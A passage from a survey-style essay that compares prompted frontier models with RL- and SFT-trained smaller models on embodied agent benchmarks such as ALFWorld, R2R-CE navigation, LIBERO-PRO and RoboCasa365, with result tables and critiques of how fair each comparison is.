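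They also write that every training method, including ordinary PPO, did better than prompting. But in their own results for the television task, PPO finished 33% of attempts and the prompted model finished 45%. PPO's figure has a standard deviation of 47 points across the three runs, which is what runs of 100%, 0% and 0% would give. So PPO probably finished every attempt in one run and none in the other two, whereas the prompted model finished a little under half in every run.

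The claim was about discounted return, and it may still hold for that measure. Suppose PPO's one good run always succeeds in 12 steps, and the prompted agent needs 30 steps when it succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.95, PPO would average 0.19 over its three runs and the prompted agent would average 0.10. Someone who only wants the television turned on eventually would still prefer the prompted agent, unless they could identify PPO's good run beforehand.

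### Small trained models against larger prompted ones

Fei and colleagues used the same prompts on ALFWorld to compare trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with several untrained models, including stronger ones. Each agent had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 steps.

| Model | Training for ALFWorld | Familiar rooms | New rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 7.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
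| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 30.0% | 32.1% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 36.4% | 31.3% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | None | 58.6% | 52.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT on expert records | 80.7% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL (Embodied Planner-R1) | 99.3% | 96.3% | 97.8% |

Replacing the small model with GPT-4o added 24 percentage points, and training the small model with RL added 67. This is better evidence for training than the kitchen tasks provide, because here the prompted models could reason in writing and see the result of each action. The standard test has 140 games in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones (*AgentWorld*, 2026), so the RL-trained agent's percentages correspond to six failures in 274 games.

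Other comparisons give the same order but different numbers. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* cites 48.0% for prompted GPT-4o and 60.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its own RL method brought a 1.5-billion-weight model to 90.1%. A different RL method in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reached 96.1% with a 7-billion-weight model. The two figures for GPT-4o are 7 points apart, so the details of the prompt and test can change a score by more than the gap between some models.

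A newer model doesn't guarantee a better score either. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B completed 14.9% of games with a ReAct prompt, about half the rate that Fei and colleagues report for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-4-26B completed 20.1%.

Gemma's success rate varied widely by task. It completed 95.8% of the games that required moving one object to a given place, but none of those that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or examining something under a lamp. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were less uneven, but it still completed 92.8% of the games that required moving one object and only 26.6% of those that involved heating.

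One possible reason is a rule specific to this game. In ALFWorld, an agent must use a single command to heat an object with the microwave. If it puts an egg inside and closes the door, which is a sensible thing to try, the egg stays cold. A model that doesn't know this rule could fail every heating task while being good at everything else, and one line in the prompt might fix the problem.

Singh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The rule files from their coding agent raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 27 points to 83.3%, a slightly larger gain than the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in the table. They also tested SkillOpt, a prompt search that keeps a revision only if it does better on a separate set of tasks. SkillOpt raised the score from 58.7% to 68.0%, though it ran the agent with different software.

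### Why 83% and 98% are hard to compare

The two studies differ in too many ways for the 14-point gap to show that RL still beats the best prompts. Singh and colleagues used a commercial model with its reasoning mode turned off, whereas Fei and colleagues' agent wrote out a thought before every action. The teams also tested on different numbers of games, 50 and 274. Singh and colleagues' coding agent saw records from a pool of 50 games, while the RL agent kept making new attempts in ALFWorld, which offers 3,553 games for training.

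Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With 50 games, a success rate of 83% has a standard error of about 5 points, so 98% is about three standard errors away. Averaging the results of the three rule files removes little of the error from an easy or hard selection of games, because all three were tried on the same 50.

A fairer test would compare two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 274 games, one using a prompt optimised for it and the other trained with RL. Testing a frontier model with the optimised prompt would also be useful. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed an ALFWorld task, turning on a lamp while holding an object, but one success is almost no evidence of its overall success rate.

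Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on the same starting model, which GRPO trained for 24,000 attempts, but none of their tasks was embodied.

In separate studies on ALFWorld, GEPA scored 74.0% and one GRPO run scored 75.8%, but they started from very different models. GEPA's model already completed 56.7% of games before its prompts were optimized. GRPO trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, which completed only 4.1% of games when prompted, according to the same table as the GRPO result. Training therefore added roughly 70 points, while prompt search added 17. Someone limited to a small model has much more reason to train it than the similar final scores suggest.

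### A ladder of models on the same household tasks

Comparing models on the same tasks with the same software helps show how much model strength matters. *Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 220 tasks in simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. A program checks the final state of the room to decide whether the agent succeeded.

People completed 97.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 83.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 77.7%, Gemini 3 Flash 72.3%, GPT-5.4 Nano 20.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 5.0%, while the three weakest models completed none. The stronger models took about 40 steps on average, compared with around 100 for several weak ones.

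After each attempt, the models answered a question about what had happened. One model that finished no tasks answered 56% of these questions correctly, compared with 74% for GPT-5.5. Weak models can therefore describe events much better than they can complete tasks. More description in their prompts may not help much if they struggle to choose a long series of actions and recover from mistakes.

None of the agents tested was trained for these tasks, so the results can't show whether prompted GPT-5.5 would beat one that was. GPT-5.5 may also have had a slight advantage, because Jiang and colleagues used the larger GPT-5.5 Pro to help construct the benchmark, though Claude Opus 4.7 came close without that connection. The comparison across models does show that a small model's results with prompting are a poor guide to what prompting can do with a large one.

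### Frontier models as navigators

Prompted models have recently beaten the published scores of trained systems in navigation. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on R2R-CE routes through scanned homes. The models ran with unchanged weights and very little help.

Each model had two tools. One returned a single picture from the robot's forward camera. The other carried out up to 50 small movements and reported how many it had executed and how many remained in the budget of 500. It didn't report collisions, so the model had to take another picture to find out whether the robot had really moved.

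The model received no map, depth measurements or position. Its instructions were the route description, the list of movements, the rule for stopping and a few tips, such as turning in place to look around. The model chose when to look, move and stop.

Over three runs of the same 100 routes, average success ranged from 38% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 83% for Claude Fable 5.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 82%. The best published trained system, Robostral Navigate, scores 77.4%. One human tester, using the same two tools on the same routes, reached 94%.

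Much of the progress came within a few model releases. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 56% of the routes, Opus 5 completed 71% and Opus 5.5 completed 82%, all with the same two tools. On RxR-CE, a related benchmark with instructions in several languages, GPT-6 Astra reached 89%, compared with 83% for the human tester and 76.5% for the best published trained system.

Prompting worked far less well with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which completed only 7% of the R2R-CE routes. Qwen-RobotNav, a model of about the same size that its developers trained for navigation, has a published score of 72.1%. The test conditions differ, but the 65-point gap is far too large for that to explain. Prompting can replace navigation training for someone with access to a frontier model, but apparently not for someone who needs a model small enough to run on the robot.

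### Help that stronger models no longer need

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much the models gained from a trained waypoint predictor, a separate network that uses a panoramic view to identify nearby places the robot could walk to. In one version, the model could move only to these waypoints. In another, it could also make small movements. A third version added SLAM, a technique for estimating the robot's position and building a map from camera and depth readings.

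They also ran some of the same models inside two existing workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav. Both use waypoints, but their programs fix when to call the model and what to do with its answer. The table gives the percentage of routes that each combination completed. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Model | Small movements | Waypoints only | Either | Either, with SLAM | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
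| Qwen3.5-4B | 5 | 43 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 67 | – | – | 49 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 | 69 | 77 | 78 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 65 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 86 | 62 | 62 |

With waypoints, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 5% to 43%. A typical route takes dozens of small movements, which give a weak model many chances to lose its way, while waypoints reduce the route to a few choices between visible places. Waypoints also come with a panoramic view, so some of the gain may come from seeing more of the room at once.

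Requiring models to use waypoints from the trained predictor added 38 points for a weak model but almost nothing for the strongest ones. The strongest models can already do most of what the predictor does, at least well enough to reach the goal. This is some of the most direct evidence that a stronger model can make a trained component unnecessary.

The predictor still had some value when it was optional. Claude Fable 5 gained only 1 point from waypoints alone but 9 points from both kinds of movement. This is probably because waypoints are convenient for crossing a room, while small movements let the agent look around a corner or reach a spot that the predictor missed. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in the study, 88%, with both kinds of movement and SLAM. Apart from those for Opus 5.5, most of these comparisons rest on a single run, so a difference of 2 or 3 points may not mean much.

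The fixed workflows helped GPT-5.5 slightly, but Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 83% to 62% in both. The waypoint predictor can't be the main cause of the drop, because Fable 5.1 completed 81% of the routes using only waypoints from the same predictor that SmartWay uses. The cause is probably the workflow's fixed sequence, since a model that notices something odd can't take another look or change its plan unless the program has a step for that.

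Zhou and colleagues also replaced the model makers' own harnesses with mini-swe-agent, a simple open-source program that passes tool calls and results back and forth. Fable 5.1 scored 84% with it, so its success didn't depend on sophisticated software from its maker. Other models' scores rose or fell by up to 8 points.

This complicates older comparisons between prompting and training. A researcher who tested a prompted model in a fixed workflow in 2024 may have chosen the best design for that year's models. Someone who puts a 2026 model into the same workflow could underestimate it by 20 points and conclude that it needs training. SayCan and the untrained agent in the salad kitchen also follow fixed loops, so a full test of modern prompting would require changing the loop as well as replacing LLaMA-7B with a frontier model.

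### How secure the navigation result is

The lead over trained systems is less certain than it looks. An 83% success rate on 100 routes has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, and the lead over Robostral Navigate is less than 6 points. Running each route three times measures how much a model varies between runs, but not whether these 100 routes happen to be easy.

Developers also tested the trained systems under different conditions, using the full set of validation routes and often different cameras or sensors. Robostral Navigate, for example, uses the simulator's own path planner to move between its predicted waypoints. Zhou and colleagues say these aren't matched comparisons.

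The problem is more serious in their object-search tests, where the agent must find something such as a television or a sink. They counted a stop within 1 metre of an approved viewpoint as a success, whereas the original rule requires 0.1 metres. On one of the three object-search benchmarks, this change alone raised the human tester's score from 43% to 85%. The best prompted model scored 81% there under the looser rule, so comparing it with the best published trained system, at 79.1%, shows very little about which is better at finding objects.

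A more serious doubt is whether the commercial models had already been trained on similar tasks. Zhou and colleagues call their agents "zero-shot" because the team did no navigation training itself, but it can't check what the vendors did. R2R-CE has been public since 2020, and a vendor may have trained its model on these routes, on similar ones or on other tasks in simulated houses.

If a model saw the test routes or their solutions, it would navigate an unfamiliar home less well than its score suggests. If it practised on other routes, the skill may be real, but it came from training that the vendor did instead of the customer. The steady rise in scores from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 could reflect better general reasoning, more practice in simulated rooms or both.

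Some evidence suggests that the models did more than memorise the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues let Claude Fable 5 steer a real four-legged robot at two indoor sites, using instructions the researchers had written themselves. It completed all four tasks that required checking a condition, such as the colour of another robot, before choosing a destination. It failed both tasks that required counting objects seen from different positions. The trials were few and hand-picked, so they can show that the skill exists outside the benchmark but can't establish a success rate.

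Who did the training may not matter to a user who only wants a robot to follow directions, but it matters for the argument about prompting. The navigation result supports the claim that a user can now skip training for this kind of task, but not the stronger claim that general knowledge from text and pictures is enough on its own.

### What frontier agents still fail at

Navigating and choosing a household robot's next step don't require holding anything. Frontier agents do much worse when they have to control a body in contact with objects. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solved its ALFWorld lamp task after 8 rounds of writing code but, in the same set of trials, failed to find a couch and sit on it in a physics simulator after 70 rounds.

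*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 35 science experiments in a simulated laboratory, where an agent controls a robot arm and sees the bench through three cameras. In one task, the agent has to determine the concentration of an acid by adding another solution and reading a pH meter. The values change every time, so the agent can't recall the answer. In five of the tasks, the goal is the best possible result, such as a model bridge that carries as much weight as possible, rather than a single quantity.

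The agent can write programs, but in the basic version they can only set the arm's joint positions and open or close the gripper. To succeed, the agent must submit an answer within the allowed error, support it with real instrument readings and put unused equipment back. A scripted solution using its own instrument readings can reach the required accuracy in all 30 measurement tasks, so the agents aren't failing because the problems are impossible.

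Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 41.4% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 25.7%, while none of the other four agents exceeded 8.6%. To find the cause, Gao and colleagues took over different parts of the work on five experiments. The table shows success rates for three of the agents.

| Help from the researchers | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
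| None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Written method and formulas | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Commands that carry out every physical operation | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The written method is the sort of information someone would add to a prompt, and it made no difference while the agents still had to move the arm. Once reliable commands handled the movement, the agents could plan most of the experiments themselves. In a further test on 27 tasks, the researchers gave them the instrument readings as text, and they calculated the right answer at least 96% of the time, showing that they knew enough physics.

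The percentages in the table are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per condition. A jump from 20% to 90% is still convincing with so few runs. The apparent harm from adding the written method to the commands is less certain, especially for the two agents that fell by only 10 points. Gao and colleagues think the agents followed the steps too rigidly, for instance by reading a pointer before the tray had stopped moving.

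Supplying exact depth information and a collision-avoiding planner for the arm didn't solve the problem, changing success rates by no more than 10 points. The planner can bring the gripper to a beaker, but the agent still has to grasp it without knocking it over.

Four of the weaker agents improved more when they received ready-made functions for grasping, carrying, placing and pressing, which the researchers had extracted from the strongest agents' successful runs. On the 30 measurement tasks, they gained between 10 and 27 points, and the best of them matched the score GPT-6 Astra got without the functions. So some physical skill can be passed from one model to another as code, without changing either model's weights.

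The functions didn't make the agents good experimenters. Finding the best design requires comparing several, but across all seven agents, 80% of the runs on the five open-ended tasks ended with one design measured or none. In many of these runs the agent never got a first design to work, but in others it stopped with plenty of time left. An instruction to keep testing might help in those other runs, and it would be easy to try.

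Gao and colleagues suggest using the laboratory for RL, since it can produce new problems indefinitely and score each attempt automatically. They didn't train an agent in it or test a VLA that had learned to grasp from demonstrations. Their results are strong evidence that frontier agents need better physical skills, but don't show whether those skills should come from training the main model, from a separate trained controller or from a larger collection of reliable functions.

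## Which approach carries over to new tasks and settings?

An agent that has learned to heat a pancake may next have to heat a new object (a pizza), do a new task (turn on a television) or work in a new house, where the rules may also differ. Training can also damage abilities the model already had, such as answering questions about chemistry. A method can do well in one of these respects and badly in another.

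### New objects and new tasks in one simulator

Tan and colleagues tested their trained VirtualHome agents on eight tasks the agents hadn't practised, with 100 attempts at each. Four tasks replaced the pancake with another food. Two involved loading a dishwasher or a washing machine, which takes much the same steps as putting a pancake in a microwave. In the last two, the agent trained on the pancake task attempted the television task, and vice versa.

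| Task | Untrained model | Agent trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 66% | 100% |
| Hamburger | 79% | 100% |
| Apple pie | 85% | 100% |
| Pizza | 64% | 100% |
| Washing a plate | 65% | 100% |
| Laundry | 35% | 100% |
| Pancake (trained on television) | 66% | 77% |
| Television (trained on pancake) | 4% | 97% |

The trained agent never failed on the first six tasks, and it finished them quickly. A perfect six-step run earns a discounted return of 0.77, and the agent averaged 0.76 on laundry and 0.77 on the other five. The untrained model averaged 0.17 on the pizza task, which implies that a typical success took more than 25 steps. So the agent had learned a routine that it could apply to a food it had not been trained on. The pretrained model presumably helps, because it already treats "pizza" much like "pancake".

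The two swapped tasks are harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues report that the untrained model succeeded 66% of the time on the pancake and 4% on the television in this test, but 81% and 45% in their main comparison. The gap between 4% and 45% is too large to be due to chance. If the higher figures are right, practice on the television didn't help with the pancake at all, though practice on the pancake still helped a lot with the television. Even compared with 66%, the gain on the pancake is less than two standard errors, and the agent typically took more than 20 steps to succeed.

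The strong television result is also puzzling because the pancake task never fills both of the agent's hands, so the agent can't learn from it to put something down first. Practice may have made the model better at choosing actions that fit the goal in its prompt, but a test of two agents is too small to show whether it did.

All eight tasks share one simulator, one style of command and one script for writing the prompts, so they don't test changes in any of these, which are the changes most likely to break a learned routine. For example, closing the microwave door on the food completes the task in VirtualHome but not in ALFWorld, so a perfect score on the pizza task in one is weak evidence of success in the other.

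### Moving a trained agent to another environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this larger change in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each in one of five text environments, then ran every copy in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, BabyAI, an online shop (WebShop), a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA) and a Minecraft crafting game (TextCraft). The table shows average scores out of 100.

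| Trained in | ALFWorld | BabyAI | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.6 | 67.0 | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 72.9 | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 |
| BabyAI | 28.1 | 88.8 | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 |
| WebShop | 24.1 | 79.2 | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 |
| SearchQA | 16.8 | 80.3 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| TextCraft | 31.5 | 78.0 | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 |

Training raised the score by about 41 points on average in the environment where it took place, and by about 3 points in other environments. Training transferred little between BabyAI and ALFWorld, the two environments with rooms and objects. Training in BabyAI added less than 2 points in ALFWorld, and training in ALFWorld added 6 points in BabyAI. Training in an online shop raised the BabyAI score by more than that.

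Training in one environment sometimes lowered a model's score in another, and these losses are hard to predict. BabyAI training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The same training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, but cut its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. A developer would have to test an agent in each new environment to find out whether training had helped or hurt it there.

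Training carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on easy ALFWorld tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 21.4 to 89.7. That fits the VirtualHome results, where the tasks changed but the interface stayed the same. Xi and colleagues found that weak transfer coincided with changes in the knowledge a task needs and in the form of its observations and actions. Carta and colleagues' grid-world agent is an extreme example, since it mostly failed once they renamed its six commands.

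There is some evidence that more varied training helps. Xi and colleagues got a better overall balance by training on a mixture of environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that agents generalize better when their training environments give them a lot of information to sort through and require harder planning. It proposes adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to the observations during training, which consistently made agents more robust in other domains. This may work because an agent that always sees the same tidy description can learn to react to its exact form.

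Fine-tuning data doesn't have to come from an embodied environment. In *Beyond Description*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model on questions about how people do things in videos, such as which hand holds a watermelon steady and which way the knife moves. The data described actions in general rather than the commands of one simulator, and the model then did better on separate tests of household planning and robot manipulation.

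A shared interface can also let a model use a trained skill on a physical robot. Fu and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write robot programs in simulation, where the software gave it exact object positions. They then tested it with realistic camera input in simulation and on a real arm.

| Task | Untrained, simulation | Trained, simulation | Untrained, real arm | Trained, real arm |
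|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 25% | 80% | 24% | 84% |
| Stack cubes | 4% | 44% | 12% | 76% |

The real-arm figures come from 25 trials each, but the gains are too large for that to matter. Fu and colleagues attribute the result to the model calling the same perception and movement functions in simulation and on the real arm. It never has to connect raw pixels to motor commands, so differences between simulated and real images matter less. The tasks didn't change, however, so this is evidence about a new setting and not about new tasks.

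### What a model forgets

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters for a household agent because the same model may have to cook a meal and then answer a question about allergies.

Tan and colleagues ran their two VirtualHome agents on four general tests. ARC Challenge contains school science questions, HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

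| Test | Original LLaMA-7B | Trained on pancake | Trained on television |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| HellaSwag | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| PIQA | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MMLU | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

They conclude that training caused no significant loss. That is fair for three of the tests, but the drop on MMLU from 0.33 to 0.30 deserves more attention than they give it. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a 3-point fall. Guessing among the four options scores 0.25, so the original model was only 8 points above guessing, and the television agent lost 3 of those points. Its scores fell from 0.47 to 0.36 in international law and from 0.34 to 0.24 in astronomy, though they rose in a few subjects, including machine learning.

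Tan and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on, so the loss is at least reversible. A robot could use the add-on for chores and switch it off for conversation.

Drops of this size are common. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists one earlier study that found a drop of about 2% on MMLU after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, and another that found a drop of about 10% after fine-tuning on a series of tasks. The size of the drop also varied a lot between models.

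Recent comparisons suggest that RL damages a model's existing skills less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models with each method on language tasks and simulated robot tasks. A model can always avoid forgetting by learning very little, so the study used many training settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between skill on the new task and skill on the old ones. RL's trade-offs were better. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses on other tasks.

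In these experiments, forgetting tracked how far training had moved the model's output probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One form of it is

KL = Σ p_new(a) × ln(p_new(a) / p_old(a))

where the sum runs over the possible outputs a. Suppose that at the start of the television task the original model reaches for the chips 60% of the time, reaches for the milk 20% of the time and otherwise does something useless. Either order works. If the expert in the records always takes the milk first, SFT pushes the milk towards 100%, and the divergence approaches ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. RL rewards both orders, so it can simply remove the useless actions. That leaves the chips at 75% and the milk at 25%, with a divergence of only 0.22. Both agents now complete this step, but SFT has also taught one of them an arbitrary preference.

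*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with Llama and Qwen models. RL forgot less than SFT while learning the target task at least as well. The paper traces this advantage to training on the model's own current outputs, rather than to the explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. Training on outputs that only approximate the current model's also helped, and such data are much more efficient to collect. A developer could therefore get some of the benefit without running full RL, for instance by fine-tuning on the agent's own recent successes.

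*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a 3-billion-weight model learning to answer science questions kept more of its original internal structure with RL, but learned more slowly. The study also found that the divergence in outputs didn't fully predict forgetting.

RL can still fail badly. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), the model being trained also had to follow written instructions for judging and improving its own actions. It got worse at following them during training, and in every run the score eventually collapsed to 0. The researchers stopped training before the collapse. Their method learns from stored attempts, many of them made by earlier versions of the model, so the collapse may be consistent with Chen and Razin's explanation. Any system that trains a model and also relies on prompting it may run the same risk. By contrast, Xi and colleagues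 trained agents in several environments one after another, and the agents lost very little of what they had learned earlier.

### A coding agent with ordinary robot software

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erase earlier abilities or fit the model to one kitchen in a way that might fail in another. However, a prompted model starts with no information about the particular robot. Chu and colleagues' OpenRUA system tests how far a strong model can get from that starting point. It gives a general coding agent, usually Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, a terminal on the robot's computer and the software that engineers already use.

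That software is ROS 2, the Robot Operating System. It streams data such as camera images, joint angles and force readings. It also responds to requests, such as one for the joint angles that would put the hand in a given position, and carries out longer operations such as moving the arm along a path. Engineers developed all of this for people to use, and Chu and colleagues add no special commands for the agent.

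The agent starts each attempt in a folder that contains documentation, a description of the robot and six short example programs for jobs such as saving a picture or opening the gripper. The opening prompt contains the task and instructions to find out what the robot can do, finish the job and check the result, but it doesn't prescribe any steps. The agent has no demonstrations, no notes from earlier attempts and no access to the benchmark's success test. It can take up to 500 turns or four hours.

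To find an object, the agent usually writes a program that combines a camera image with depth readings. The basic calculation is short:

sideways distance = (pixels from the image centre × depth) / focal length

With a focal length of 579 pixels, a point 100 pixels from the image centre and 1.2 metres away lies about 21 centimetres to the side. The program then converts this position into the robot's coordinates. The agent wrote such measurement programs in 97% of 1,500 attempts. In half the attempts, it also ran programs that used sensor readings to adjust a movement or decide when to stop.

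In one attempt, the agent missed a ketchup bottle and knocked it over. It detected the failure from a new picture and the gap between the gripper's fingers. Although no one had prepared a routine for fallen bottles, the agent then worked out from the depth readings how the bottle was lying, planned a different grasp and put the bottle upright in a basket.

### Swapped objects and changed instructions

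LIBERO-PRO makes two changes that are especially hard for trained policies. In the position tests, objects trade places, so a frying pan stands where a coffee pot was. In the task tests, the instruction changes from putting the coffee pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there. The table averages results over three groups of tasks. The first three systems are VLAs, and CaP-Agent0 is Fu and colleagues' prompted coding agent.

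| System | Positions swapped | Task changed | Average of six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 25.0% | 0.7% | 12.8% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 20.0% | 16.3% | 18.2% |
| Pigey (agent with π0.5) | 54.7% | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| Harness VLA (agent with a VLA) | 85.7% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| OpenRUA | 91.7% | 92.0% | 91.8% |

OpenVLA and π0 both succeed more than 90% of the time in the original scenes but score zero in the changed ones, which suggests that they learned each movement for a particular layout. OpenRUA has to measure where the frying pan is in every attempt, so moving the pan makes little difference.

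Trained policies do have trouble with new tasks and settings, but how much varies between studies. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on the original tasks and reports 36.7% success with swapped positions and 23.3% with changed tasks, where the table shows only 0.7%. The fine-tuned model also succeeded in 98.3% of attempts when the instruction was reworded and 95.0% when the objects changed. A trained policy can therefore handle some changes, but it struggles to go somewhere new or do something new with familiar objects.

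Li and colleagues also tested their own prompted system, in which a vision-language model chooses small movements such as "forward 12 millimetres". It completed 66.7% of the original tasks and 53.8% of the altered ones. π0.5 completed 98.3% of the original tasks but did worse than the prompted system when positions or tasks changed.

Fu and colleagues' results show the same pattern, but more weakly. CaP-Agent0 did no better than π0.5 when objects swapped places, but much better when the instruction changed. It used models from 2025 and could act only through a fixed set of functions. Prompting therefore already had an advantage on new tasks under those conditions, but a success rate above 90% seems to require a newer model, a less restrictive interface, or both. OpenRUA's success also depends heavily on its model. On a harder group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, it succeeded 72.5% of the time with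 Opus 5 and 24.0% with Sonnet 5, a weaker model from the same company.

Chu and colleagues took the other systems' scores from published papers and didn't rerun them. Their own scoring counts an attempt as a success if the goal held at any moment, even if the agent later undid it. As with the navigation results, nobody outside the vendor can check whether Opus 5 had been trained on similar simulated tasks. None of these limitations is likely to explain the difference of almost 80 points between OpenRUA and π0.5. They matter more for OpenRUA's 4-point lead over Harness VLA, although Harness VLA also had advantages that OpenRUA lacked.

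### Fitting a nut over a peg

Coding agents differ most on a task in Fu and colleagues' benchmark where the robot has to fit a nut over a peg. OpenRUA succeeded in all 100 attempts. The earlier coding agents CaP-Agent0, RHO and ASPIRE succeeded 0%, 1% and 9% of the time, even though all three could use programs or skills from earlier attempts.

Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to access to force readings. The earlier agents worked through an interface with functions for finding objects, planning grasps and moving joints, but none for measuring force in simulation. More experience with those functions couldn't make up for the missing readings. Through ROS 2, the agent could use force readings to detect whether the nut had caught on the peg.

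In one successful attempt, the agent located the nut and two pegs with an overhead camera and checked their positions with a second. After gripping the nut's handle, it compared the gap between the fingers (30.35 mm) with its earlier estimate of the handle's width (30.4 mm). It then lowered the nut in seven short movements and read the force sensor after each.

Force readings probably helped, but they can't be the only explanation. Programs that Fu and colleagues wrote by hand reached 80% on the same task through the interface without force readings. An agent that measured positions as carefully as those programmers did could presumably have done the same. OpenRUA also used a newer model than any of the three earlier agents. Separating these causes would require repeating the test with the force sensor hidden from OpenRUA. The agent's use of the sensor is weak evidence that the readings helped,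 since it also read the sensor in 97% of attempts at lifting and stacking blocks, which don't require careful insertion.

### Unfamiliar jobs in the kitchen

Prompting looks less effective on RoboCasa365, because the tasks are longer and the robot has to drive around the kitchen. The test uses 18 single skills and 32 sequences of skills. Half of the sequences appear in the benchmark's main training data, and the other half, which Nasiriany and colleagues label "unseen", don't.

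| System | Single skills | Seen sequences | Unseen sequences | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, main training data only | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| GR00T N1.5, further trained on the 50 test tasks | 68.5% | 40.6% | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| RLDX-1 | 60.0% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Harness VLA (agent with RLDX-1) | 92.0% | 61.0% | 13.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenRUA | 61.1% | 26.3% | 28.1% | 39.4% |

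GR00T N1.5 and RLDX-1 are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Overall, OpenRUA scores well below both the further-trained GR00T and Harness VLA. At first sight, GR00T also does better on the unseen sequences, with 42.1% against 28.1%.

But "unseen" in that row means only that the tasks were missing from the main training data. Before the test, the further-trained GR00T learned from demonstrations of these same tasks. Nasiriany and colleagues had recorded 500 demonstrations per task, in the kitchens they used for testing. Without that extra training, GR00T completed 0.2% of the unseen sequences. The fair comparison for a job that nobody has demonstrated is therefore 28.1% for OpenRUA against 0.2% for GR00T, 5.0% for RLDX-1 and 13.8% for Harness VLA. Training does better if someone can record hundreds of demonstrations of the exact job.

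Nasiriany and colleagues trained four policies on 300 tasks and tested them on the unseen sequences in the training kitchens. The best completed only 4.4%, so unfamiliar rooms aren't the main reason for the low scores.

OpenRUA trained on neither the seen nor the unseen sequences, so the fact that it does equally well on both suggests that the two groups are about equally hard. RLDX-1's fall from 21.3% to 5.0% is then mostly due to what it had trained on. Harness VLA also falls on unseen sequences, even though a strong coding agent directs it. A good planner could get much more out of the trained controller on familiar tasks, but on new ones the two together did worse than an agent that wrote its own movements.

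Many of OpenRUA's failures result from missing knowledge about the environment. In 125 of the 302 failed RoboCasa365 attempts that Chu and colleagues examined, the agent ran out of time while dealing with undocumented behaviour, such as a freezer door that swung shut while the robot fetched another tray. In other failures, the agent lacked information about what counted as success. For example, it stopped after opening drawers by 62 to 136 millimetres when the test required more than 140.

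These failures resemble the case of the cutting board that holds only one item. Because OpenRUA starts every attempt with a fresh folder, the agent has to rediscover such rules each time. A line in the documentation might fix several of these failures, and so might practice, which is presumably part of what GR00T gained from its demonstrations.

### Cameras without depth, and real robots

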